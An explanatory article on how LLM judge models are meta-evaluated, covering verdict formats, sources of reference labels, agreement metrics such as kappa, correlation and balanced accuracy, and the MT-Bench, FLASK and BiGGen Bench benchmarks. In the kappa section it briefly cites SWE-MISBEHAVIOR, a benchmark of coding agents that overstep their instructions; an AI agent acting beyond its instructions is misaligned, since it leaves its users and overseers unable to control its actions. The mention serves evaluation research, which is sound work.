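# Benchmarks for LLM judges: absolute scoring, pairwise choice and classification

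## What it means to test a judge model

A judge model grades, compares or labels the output of other models. Most judge models are large language models (LLMs) working from a written instruction, and using an LLM this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Testing the judge itself is called meta-evaluation. A researcher collects cases with known verdicts, runs the judge on them, and measures how often or how closely its verdicts match the known ones. The set of cases is called a benchmark, and the known verdicts are its reference labels.

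Researchers use models to grade other models mostly because it is slow for people to read the answers. A program can check a multiple-choice letter but not a travel blog post. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, which helps little when many different texts would be acceptable. People can judge the answers, but this takes a lot of labor. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) needed 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, for about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $12 per 1,000 verdicts as a judge, with a median wait of 1.89 seconds for each.

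Developers now use judge models' verdicts to score training data, decide on releases and rank saved versions of a model during training, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RankJudge*. They warn that a leaderboard built on a weak judge may reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. A model that can do a task may also still grade it badly. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Some of the failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly, but the answers it was shown had misled it. Having GPT-4 solve each problem first and adding its solution to the grading prompt cut the failures to 3 of 20.

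Newer judges fail on other tasks, such as judging long documents. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Without a rubric (written grading criteria) or a reference text, GPT-5.2 matched the expert verdicts 46% of the time on average.

### One prompt as three kinds of item

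Chen and colleagues break a test item into an instruction, the content to judge and a reference judgment. The judge receives only the instruction and the content. Depending on the benchmark, it then gives its verdict as an absolute score, a pairwise choice or a classification.

An example from Zheng and colleagues works for absolute scoring, pairwise choice and classification. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, produces three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on it, produces three developed points on interest rates, inflation and employment. However, its answer wrongly states that bond purchases push mortgage rates up, when they raise bond prices and so push rates down.

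| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | The questions, one model's answer, a rubric and a scale such as 1 to 5 | A number, often with a written critique | Scores that track the reference scores across many items |
| Pairwise choice | The questions and both answers, in some order | A or B; some benchmarks also allow a tie | The same choice as the reference label |
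| Classification | One answer, often a source passage, and a fixed list of labels | One label, such as "supported" or "hallucinated" | The same label as the reference |

GPT-4, the judge in this example, preferred Vicuna's answer and described it as "relevant and accurate". The preference is easy to defend because the other answer contains no real examples, but Vicuna's answer is wrong about bond yields. GPT-4 would be correct on a pairwise item. On a classification item with a textbook passage on bond yields as evidence, the correct label would be "hallucinated", and GPT-4 would fail if it again judged the answer accurate. With absolute scoring, the result would depend on how many points the rubric takes off for a false statement in an otherwise well-organised answer.

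Pairwise choice also scales worse than absolute scoring. Comparing every pair of six models takes 15 comparisons per question, and comparing every pair of 100 models takes 4,950, while absolute scoring takes one verdict per answer. A researcher can turn scores into choices by taking the higher-scoring answer, but this loses some information. For first-turn answers in the 2023 study, GPT-4's scores and its direct choices gave the same winner 97% of the time when both produced one. Including ties and order-dependent verdicts lowered agreement to 70%.

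People give different verdicts in different formats too. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practising attorneys both score and compare model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, constructed at three levels of quality. The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. This favours pairwise labels, at least for this kind of work, but users may want a different format. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report for a small judge model, reports from more than 100 user interviews that practitioners prefer absolute scores and seldom have pairs to compare.

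### Where reference labels come from

The obvious way to test a judge is to compare it with human ratings, which can show that it agrees with a particular group of people working under particular instructions. Those people may be experts or members of the public, as on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Experts and visitors alike disagree among themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that when people rated essays by English learners, one rater's score matched the rounded average of the others only 51.4% of the time. A rounding rule decided 46.8% of the final labels because the average fell exactly halfway between two levels. A judge that misses such a label by one level may be doing no worse than a human rater.

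Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a suite, meaning a group of benchmarks reported together. According to *J1* (2025), it contains 10,200 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and 12,700 correctness pairs from tests with verifiable answers. Each correctness pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same prompt, labelled by an automatic check. These labels can show whether a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones, but not how well it judges prose style. An answer that reaches the right result by bad reasoning also still counts as the better one.

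Another approach is to plant the error. For RankJudge, Tang and colleagues had a model write pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. The flaw comes from a list of seven, such as contradicting an earlier statement or inventing an answer that the document does not contain. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can give the judge credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The method depends on the generator following its instructions, so a second model checks every pair. A human audit still found label noise concentrated among the hardest pairs, which the researchers trim. Success on planted flaws also does not show how well a judge would handle errors that models make unprompted.

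The cheapest labels come from a stronger model. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 paper on absolute scoring, describes the reference scores in its field as coming "from human raters or GPT-4". *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) uses newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as its reference judges. Comparing a judge with a stronger model makes sense for a company deciding whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but it cannot show that either judge is right. Chen and colleagues object to this comparison in judge benchmarks because it is circular.

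A benchmark that takes its labels from one judge can miss errors which that judge shares with the judge being tested. Rao and Callison-Burch ran several judges on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts and selected the most confident errors of one judge, a model called Jev. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. If one of those LLM judges had supplied the reference labels, nearly all of these errors would have counted as correct. Noise in the human labels could account for part of the overlap, but a gap that size is a good reason to distrust a judge benchmark whose labels come only from another judge.

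Studies often mix these sources, so "error" means different things on different benchmarks. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) counts a panel of judges as wrong when it disagrees with a voter on Chatbot Arena, with the answer key on the multiple-choice test MMLU, or with an expert's preference on the instruction-following benchmark LLMBar.

### Generative judges, reward models and decision models

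A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, usually with a critique. It can be a general model with a grading prompt or a model trained to judge. Selene Mini, for example, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers trained further on 577,000 examples of judging. Generative judges can handle all the verdict formats. Most benchmarks check only the verdict, so a high score is weak evidence that the critiques are good.

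A reward model returns a number and no explanation. Its usual job is in training or in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-rated one. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) sets out the standard method. The model gives answer a to question q a score r(q, a), and training on pairs of a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻ minimises

−log σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)),

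where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores matters, and adding ten to both would change nothing, so the numbers have no fixed meaning such as "4 out of 5". Pairwise benchmarks therefore suit reward models and absolute scoring does not. A reward model that scores each answer separately also has a position flip rate of zero by construction. (That rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.) There is a variant that reads both answers together, and it has no such guarantee.

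Decision models are the newest of the three. The company TypeSafe introduced one, Jev, in September 2026, and Google, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Perplexity now have their own. A decision model takes some material and a typed question (yes or no, a choice among labels, or a level on a scale) and returns a probability for every allowed answer, without writing any text. Li and colleagues reproduce a request in which the evidence is a ledger entry recording a delivery of 11 crates and the claim is that 11 crates were delivered. Jev returned a probability of 1.0 for "supported" and 0 for both "contradicted" and "unknown". Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, about 1/277 of what GPT-6 Astra cost.

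How well Jev judges depends heavily on the benchmark. Li and colleagues found it within three points of GPT-6 where a judge can find the verdict in the text, and 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) then tested 14 decision models on JudgeBench, a pairwise benchmark of objective correctness. They scored between 66.6% and 84.6%, against 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. The decision models' lack of reasoning seems to explain much of the gap. A small generative model the same size as the weakest decision model scored about the same as that model without reasoning, and 84.0% with reasoning. When given a reference answer to compare against, 11 of the 14 decision models scored above 90%.

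### Benchmarks that use a judge and benchmarks that test one

An MT-Bench score can measure how well a model performs as a chat assistant or how well it judges other models' answers, and the two kinds of score are not comparable. In 2023, GPT-4 answered the benchmark's 80 two-part questions as a chat assistant and scored 8.99 out of ten, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. Selene Mini's 2025 score of 0.746 rates it as a judge, and is the correlation between the scores it gave to other models' answers and the reference scores for the same answers.

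FLASK, which breaks a response's score down by skill, and BiGGen Bench, which has separate criteria for every item, are also used both to grade models and to test judges. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to evaluate language models, and the 2025 conference version covers 100 models, graded by five evaluator models. *Atla Selene Mini*, however, lists both benchmarks among its tests of judges, with correlations of 0.613 on FLASK and 0.584 on BiGGen Bench. The quickest way to tell which use is meant is to check whether the rows of the results table are chat models all marked by one judge, or judges compared against fixed labels.

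Even when it is used to test judges, "MT-Bench" can refer to different data. Chen and colleagues count 4,796 judging instances in it, while Subramanian used 313 pairs on which the human vote was not a tie. Subramanian also reported accuracy on pairwise choices, whereas the Selene Mini report gives a correlation.

The two uses depend on each other, because a ranking of chat models is only as good as the judge behind it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that using a single judge limits how reliable such a ranking can be, however many questions the benchmark contains. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own grading protocol raised this limit from 0.623 to 0.798, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. *JudgeArena* (2026) puts both kinds of test in one software framework, so users can check a judge before relying on its rankings.

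### From agreement studies to a crowded field

In 2023 researchers mainly wanted to know whether language models could work as judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labelers on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where neither called a tie, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Chiang and Lee reported that language models given the same instructions as human evaluators rated text consistently with experts. LLMBar, also from 2023, is a harder test because some of its 419 pairs were built to mislead a judge about which answer followed the instructions.

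Several larger or harder benchmarks followed in 2024. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and JudgeBench draws its pairs from questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code that have objectively correct answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judge benchmarks into four groups, for general performance, bias, difficult tasks and particular domains. RewardBench 2 and AgentRewardBench came out in 2025. In RewardBench 2 the judge picks the best of four answers, and AgentRewardBench covers agents working on the web.

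Most of the 2026 benchmarks cover what earlier ones left out. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of long documents because answers in the seven benchmarks they surveyed averaged between 94 and 446 tokens. RankJudge added long conversations, JudgmentBench added legal work, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges in several languages. The same judge can get quite different results on different benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 judges on three of the older benchmarks, and GPT-5.4-mini came last on MT-Bench, sixteenth on JudgeBench and fifteenth on RewardBench.

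## Measuring agreement between a judge and the reference labels

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, also known as exact match or raw agreement. If the judge's verdict equals the reference label on m of n items,

accuracy = m / n.

Accuracy suits pairwise choice and classification. It is strict on a 1-to-5 scale, because when the reference is 5, a 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1. Accuracy also depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. A judge that picks at random between two answers scores about 50%, and a judge that calls every response "safe" scores 95% if 95% of the responses are safe.

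### Accuracy with and without ties

When people can call a tie, accuracy can be computed in two ways. One counts every pair and treats "tie" as a third label, and the other counts only the pairs with a winner. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 81% between two people, with ties left out. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63% on first-turn answers. Random verdicts would score about 50% without ties and 33% with them.

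Part of the gap between GPT-4's 85% agreement with people and the 81% agreement among people comes from how agreement is defined, so the gap alone doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. With ties excluded, the majority vote agreed with individual labelers 90% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for GPT-4.

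Dropping ties also makes the test easier, because it removes close comparisons, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties concentrate in comparisons between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the preference. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side instead keeps these comparisons in the data.

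Judges can call ties too, and their tie rates vary widely. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn queries. The judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which compared search results by relevance, called ties on about 24% to over 45% of pairs. When they picked a winner, they were right more than 85% of the time, so accuracy calculated without ties made them look reliable even though they often failed to choose. The prompt also affects the tie rate. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), an instruction to call a tie whenever the final answers matched produced ties on 100% of the pairs. Pairwise accuracy should therefore be reported with the judge's tie rate.

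### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items to which both raters gave the same label. To get the chance agreement, p_e, a researcher multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people labeled whether outputs met a rubric. The groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808, which corresponds to a chance agreement of 50%.

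Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, treat all disagreements as equal when the labels are "consistent" and "inconsistent". For 1-to-5 scores they use an ordinal distance, so that a three-point disagreement counts for more than a one-point disagreement. Kappa in its basic form suits pairwise choice and classification, while alpha with an ordinal distance also suits absolute scoring. There is a weighted kappa for scores too.

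Correcting for chance can show that high agreement means little. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 79.1% to 92.6% when the researchers withheld the correct answer from the judges. Kappa, which corrects for chance, rose only from 0.419 to 0.559 because the judges had started giving most items the same verdict.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports a kappa between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators of 0.85 on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others, which it attributes largely to the rarity of those violations. The same problem can arise with scores. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which rates extracted legal reasoning, weighted kappa was −0.11 on one criterion, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and all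 were within one point.

A low kappa on skewed labels may still correctly indicate a poor judge. Suppose that people find two violations in 100 agent runs, and the judge misses both and flags two other runs. The judge and the people agree on 96 runs, chance agreement is 0.9608, and kappa is −0.02. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves out kappa for skewed labels and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less chance agreement in such cases. They would be 0.92 and 0.96 here, even though the judge missed both violations. With only two violations in the data, no single number can show whether the judge is good at finding them, so the researcher should report the counts or collect more violations.

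### Why kappa fell 34 to 41 points below exact match

*Reliability without Validity* is the largest comparison of accuracy and kappa for LLM judges. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The study collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, including those from separate tests of answer order and repeated runs. It set the temperature (the randomness of the output) to 0 and turned off or limited the models' reasoning where it could, so the results do not describe these models at their full capability.

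On MT-Bench, exact match averaged 83% and kappa about 0.44. The gap between them ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across the judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an exact match of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. *Reliability without Validity* attributes the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which is about one third with three balanced labels (A, B and tie) and counts toward exact match.

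The arithmetic does not support this. With chance agreement of one third, 83% agreement gives

κ = (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.75.

That is a gap of about 8 points. Kappa would fall to 0.44 only if chance agreement were about 69%, which is impossible with balanced labels.

More likely, the two measures cover different pairs. *Reliability without Validity* says its exact match excludes pairs with a human label of tie. It mentions no such exclusion for kappa, which it describes as the standard formula. It also lists MT-Bench as 2,391 items with the labels A, B and tie. Kappa therefore almost certainly includes the human ties, and a judge that rarely calls a tie gets nearly all of them wrong.

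For example, suppose people prefer A in 38 of 100 pairs, prefer B in 38 and call the other 24 ties. The judge never calls a tie, chooses A and B equally often, and matches the human choice on 85% of the 76 pairs with a winner.

| Pairs counted | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 76 without a human tie | 0.850 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All 100 | 0.646 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

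Exact match without ties (85%) is 42 points higher than kappa with ties (0.43), a gap close to those in the study. Correcting for chance on the same pairs accounts for only 15 of those points, and adding the ties accounts for the other 27. The assumed tie rate is realistic. In Zheng and colleagues' first-turn data, at least one of two human votes was a tie in 242 of 721 comparisons, so between 17% and 34% of votes were ties.

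Other results are consistent with this. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) counted ties in both agreement and kappa on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The best configuration reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. This gap of only 16 points implies chance agreement of about 36%. RewardBench has no ties, and the 21-judge study put its answers in random order, so chance agreement should be 50%. The average exact match of 91% would then give a gap of about 9 points, close to the reported 10.

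The study's alpha values are another clue, because alpha is lower than kappa when the two raters use the labels at different rates. This is because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, whereas alpha pools them. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.005 to 0.020 below kappa for all 21 judges, and in the worked example it would be about 0.02 below. On RewardBench, alpha and kappa were identical to three decimal places.

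None of this makes the reported kappas wrong. If ties matter in practice, 0.44 fairly describes judges that seldom recognise them. But the 34-to-41-point gap does not measure how far chance inflates accuracy, so subtracting it from other accuracy figures would not correct them for chance.

### Correlation for absolute scores

For absolute scoring, researchers usually report a correlation between the judge's scores x and the reference scores y. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

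r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Kendall correlation counts pairs of items:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order. Versions of Kendall for tied scores adjust the denominator. Spearman and Kendall suit a judge whose scores will only rank responses, but they ignore how large the differences between scores are.

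A constant error also leaves all of these correlations unchanged. If the correct scores for four responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, each correlation is 1 even though every score is one point too high.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
| Exact match | 0% |
| Within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, weighted by squared distance | 0.71 |
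| Average signed difference | +1.00 |

This judge is perfect for ranking responses but would be a bad choice for applying a rule such as "release only answers that score at least 4". The average signed difference (the judge's score minus the reference score) shows this problem, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports it alongside correlations. Three LLM judges in that benchmark scored 300 items on a five-point scale, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.82 with one another. They gave exactly the same score 59% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. A report could make the same judges look mediocre or excellent depending on which of these figures it gives.

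Coarse reference scores also limit correlation. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used judges' pairwise choices to rank a set of student essays and compared the rankings with human scores. The human scores were equal for 28.2% of the pairs, possibly because the scale was too coarse to record a difference. Leaving out these tied pairs raised the rank correlation for every judge, for instance from 0.677 to 0.735 for GPT-5.4-nano.

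A high correlation can also hide an error that favours one model over another, which is more serious than a constant error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that validate a judge against people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one model looks statistically significant.

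Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the judge's results. In its simplest form, the corrected average score is the judge's average over all items plus the average of (human score − judge score) over the labelled items. His software requires at least 15 human labels. He suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63).

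### F1 and balanced accuracy for rare labels

In classification, the label of interest is often rare: a safety violation, say, or an invented fact. If that label is the "positive" one, TP and FN are the positives that the judge catches and misses, and TN and FP are the negatives that it passes and wrongly flags. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

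F1 combines the share of positives that the judge catches (recall) with the share of its positive labels that are correct (precision). It ignores true negatives, and it changes if the researcher swaps which label is positive. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on positives and on negatives, so a judge that always gives the same label scores 50% however rare the other label is. It doesn't show whether the judge's errors are false positives or false negatives.

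*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. The table adds kappa, calculated from the same counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

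Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different models commit violations. If two models' true violation rates differ by Δ, the judge will on average measure a difference of J · Δ, where J is the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate. J also equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. For a true difference of 10 points, judge A would measure about 6.1 points on average and judge B about 4.9. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

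This is a good argument for balanced accuracy in that job, although it leaves out the noise that false alarms add. If two models have violation rates of 5% and 10% and are tested on separate samples of prompts, detecting the difference would take about as many prompts with judge A as with judge B. If a person has to review every flag, judge B may well be preferable, because 41% of its flags are correct, compared with 32% of judge A's.

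### Calibration error

Some judges return a probability with each verdict. Calibration error measures whether those probabilities match how often the judge is right. Li and colleagues take the probability of the judge's chosen label as its confidence, and sort the verdicts into ten bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and the other terms are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. If a judge is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 95% confidence, that bin contributes an error of 15 points, weighted by its size.

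Calibration error can be used with any verdict format that includes probabilities, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence can't be used to choose which verdicts to check. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. The decision model Jev had an AUROC of 0.84 on pairs written in matching styles, but 0.76 on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written. They also report the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, which reflects both calibration and accuracy.

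### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A benchmark is a sample of the cases that a judge might face, so any score on it is uncertain. For accuracy p on n independent items, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 90% accuracy on 350 pairs, the size of the JudgeBench set in the 21-judge study, the formula gives an interval of about 3 points either way, or 87% to 93%. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs. The formula becomes unreliable for small samples and for accuracies near 0 or 100%. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Arawjo warns against it for sets of fewer than 100 items.

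The formula also assumes that the items are independent. MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons all concern answers to the same 80 questions, so they provide less information than 2,391 unrelated comparisons would. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's verdicts together. *Reliability without Validity* gives no intervals, on the grounds that its scores cover each benchmark in full. That is reasonable for describing those items, but a reader needs intervals to assess which judge will do better on new ones.

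To compare two judges, the researcher should run both on the same items and look at where they differ. Suppose judge A is right on 315 of 350 pairs (90%) and judge B on 301 (86%). If they had judged separate sets of pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 9 points, and judge B might be just as good. Now suppose they judged the same pairs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
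|---|---|---|
| A right | 296 | 19 |
| A wrong | 5 | 30 |

The 326 pairs on which both judges were right or both were wrong don't show which judge is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 24. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses this test to compare judges of step-by-step reasoning. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The interval for the difference narrows to about 1 to 7 points.

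Pairing reduces the required number of items most when the judges find the same items hard. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard and found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. Pairing requires item-level verdicts, which is a good reason to publish them along with the averages.

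Comparing many judges can also produce false positives. With 21 judges there are 210 pairs, and if all the judges were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Soumik used a less strict version, Holm-Bonferroni, on 20 tests of whether changes to the judging procedure improved agreement with people. Five results passed the 5% threshold before the correction and three passed after it.

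## Benchmarks for absolute scoring: MT-Bench, FLASK and BiGGen Bench

To test absolute scoring, researchers have the judge score responses that already have reference scores, then correlate the two sets. Papers on judge models often use MT-Bench, FLASK and BiGGen Bench for this, all on a scale of 1 to 5. The benchmarks differ in how specific their rubrics are and in who gave the reference scores.

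| | MT-Bench | FLASK | BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions | 1,740, of which 200 have human scores | 765, in 77 tasks |
| Rubrics | One per question, added later | One for each of 12 skills | One per item |
| Human reference scores | None | 2,001 | 2,780 |
| GPT-4 reference scores | 320 | 2,001 | 68,805 |
| Average reference score | 3.49 (GPT-4) | 3.81 (human), 3.62 (GPT-4) | 3.49 (human), 3.17 (GPT-4) |

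The counts and averages of the reference scores come from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*.

### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench to compare chat assistants. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, coding, maths and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. For example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In the original study, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 using a general prompt about qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

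Researchers still use MT-Bench this way to grade chat models. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) uses GPT-4o with the standard MT-Bench prompts, and takes the median of three scores because the judge's output varies even at temperature zero. But this method provides no reference scores to test a judge against, because the human labelers in the original study voted on pairs of answers rather than scoring each answer.

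Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) adapted MT-Bench to test absolute scoring in *Prometheus*, which introduced a 13-billion-parameter judge model trained to apply whatever rubric the user supplies. They wrote a rubric by hand for each of the 80 questions, had GPT-4 write reference answers, and kept only the last turn of each conversation. Four chat models from 2023 generated 320 responses. GPT-4 scored these from 1 to 5, so a correlation on this version of MT-Bench measures agreement with GPT-4.

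They also collected human scores for 45 rubrics sampled from MT-Bench and two other test sets. Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. This difference is weak evidence that Prometheus was the better judge, because with 45 independent cases the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. The researchers had also built one of the three test sets by the same procedure as Prometheus's training data.

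### FLASK

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, replaced the single overall score with separate scores for 12 skills, which they group into four abilities.

| Ability | Skills |
|---|---|
| User alignment | Readability, harmlessness, conciseness |
| Problem handling | Completeness, metacognition, comprehension, insightfulness |
| Background knowledge | Commonsense understanding, factuality |
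| Logical thinking | Efficiency, correctness and robustness of the logic |

According to the FLASK project page (Team FLASK, 2023), logical correctness measures whether the final answer is right, while logical robustness measures whether the reasoning avoids contradictions and handles edge cases. Metacognition measures whether the response admits uncertainty and discloses its limits.

FLASK's 1,740 prompts come from 122 existing datasets. GPT-4 picked the three most relevant skills for each prompt, and people accepted 95% of its choices on a sample of 200. The grader, whether a person or a model, receives the prompt, a reference answer, the response and a rubric for each chosen skill, then scores each skill separately. A clearly written but wrong solution to a maths problem might get 1 for logical correctness and 5 for readability. Each of the 89 hardest prompts also has its own checklist,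 which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers pruned.

FLASK's human scores cover only 200 prompts. Ten labelers from fields such as mathematics, economics and chemistry graded responses from GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna and Alpaca. *Prometheus 2* (2024) describes this set as containing 2,000 responses, but four models answering 200 prompts produce only 800. The larger number probably counts each skill score separately. If so, the 2,001 reference scores are not independent, and a correlation on FLASK is less certain than one based on 2,001 independent scores.

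GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.732 with the labelers' scores. Ye and colleagues then removed parts of the grading prompt one at a time:

| GPT-4's grading prompt | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.732 |
| Without the skill rubrics | 0.696 |
| Without a written rationale before the score | 0.683 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.566 |

The reference answer mattered far more than the rubrics. The correlation was 0.673 with one overall score instead of separate skill scores. However, the researchers assigned that overall score to every skill, so it could not reflect any differences people saw between skills.

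The human scores have weaknesses too. Ye and colleagues found that labelers tended to give middle scores and to tire on demanding tasks such as checking code. GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's style over Bard's on some skills, but the labelers did not.

### BiGGen Bench

BiGGen Bench has a separate rubric for every item. Kim, Suk and colleagues cover nine capabilities: instruction following, grounding (keeping to the supplied instructions and context), reasoning, planning, refinement, safety, theory of mind, tool use and multilingual ability. Each capability has 7 to 10 tasks. In one grounding item, the system message tells the model to use a metaphor from nature, and the user asks how to write better. The criterion is whether the response is creative and contains such a metaphor. A generic rubric would not check for the metaphor. The one in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*,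 for instance, gives a 5 to any answer that "is excellent".

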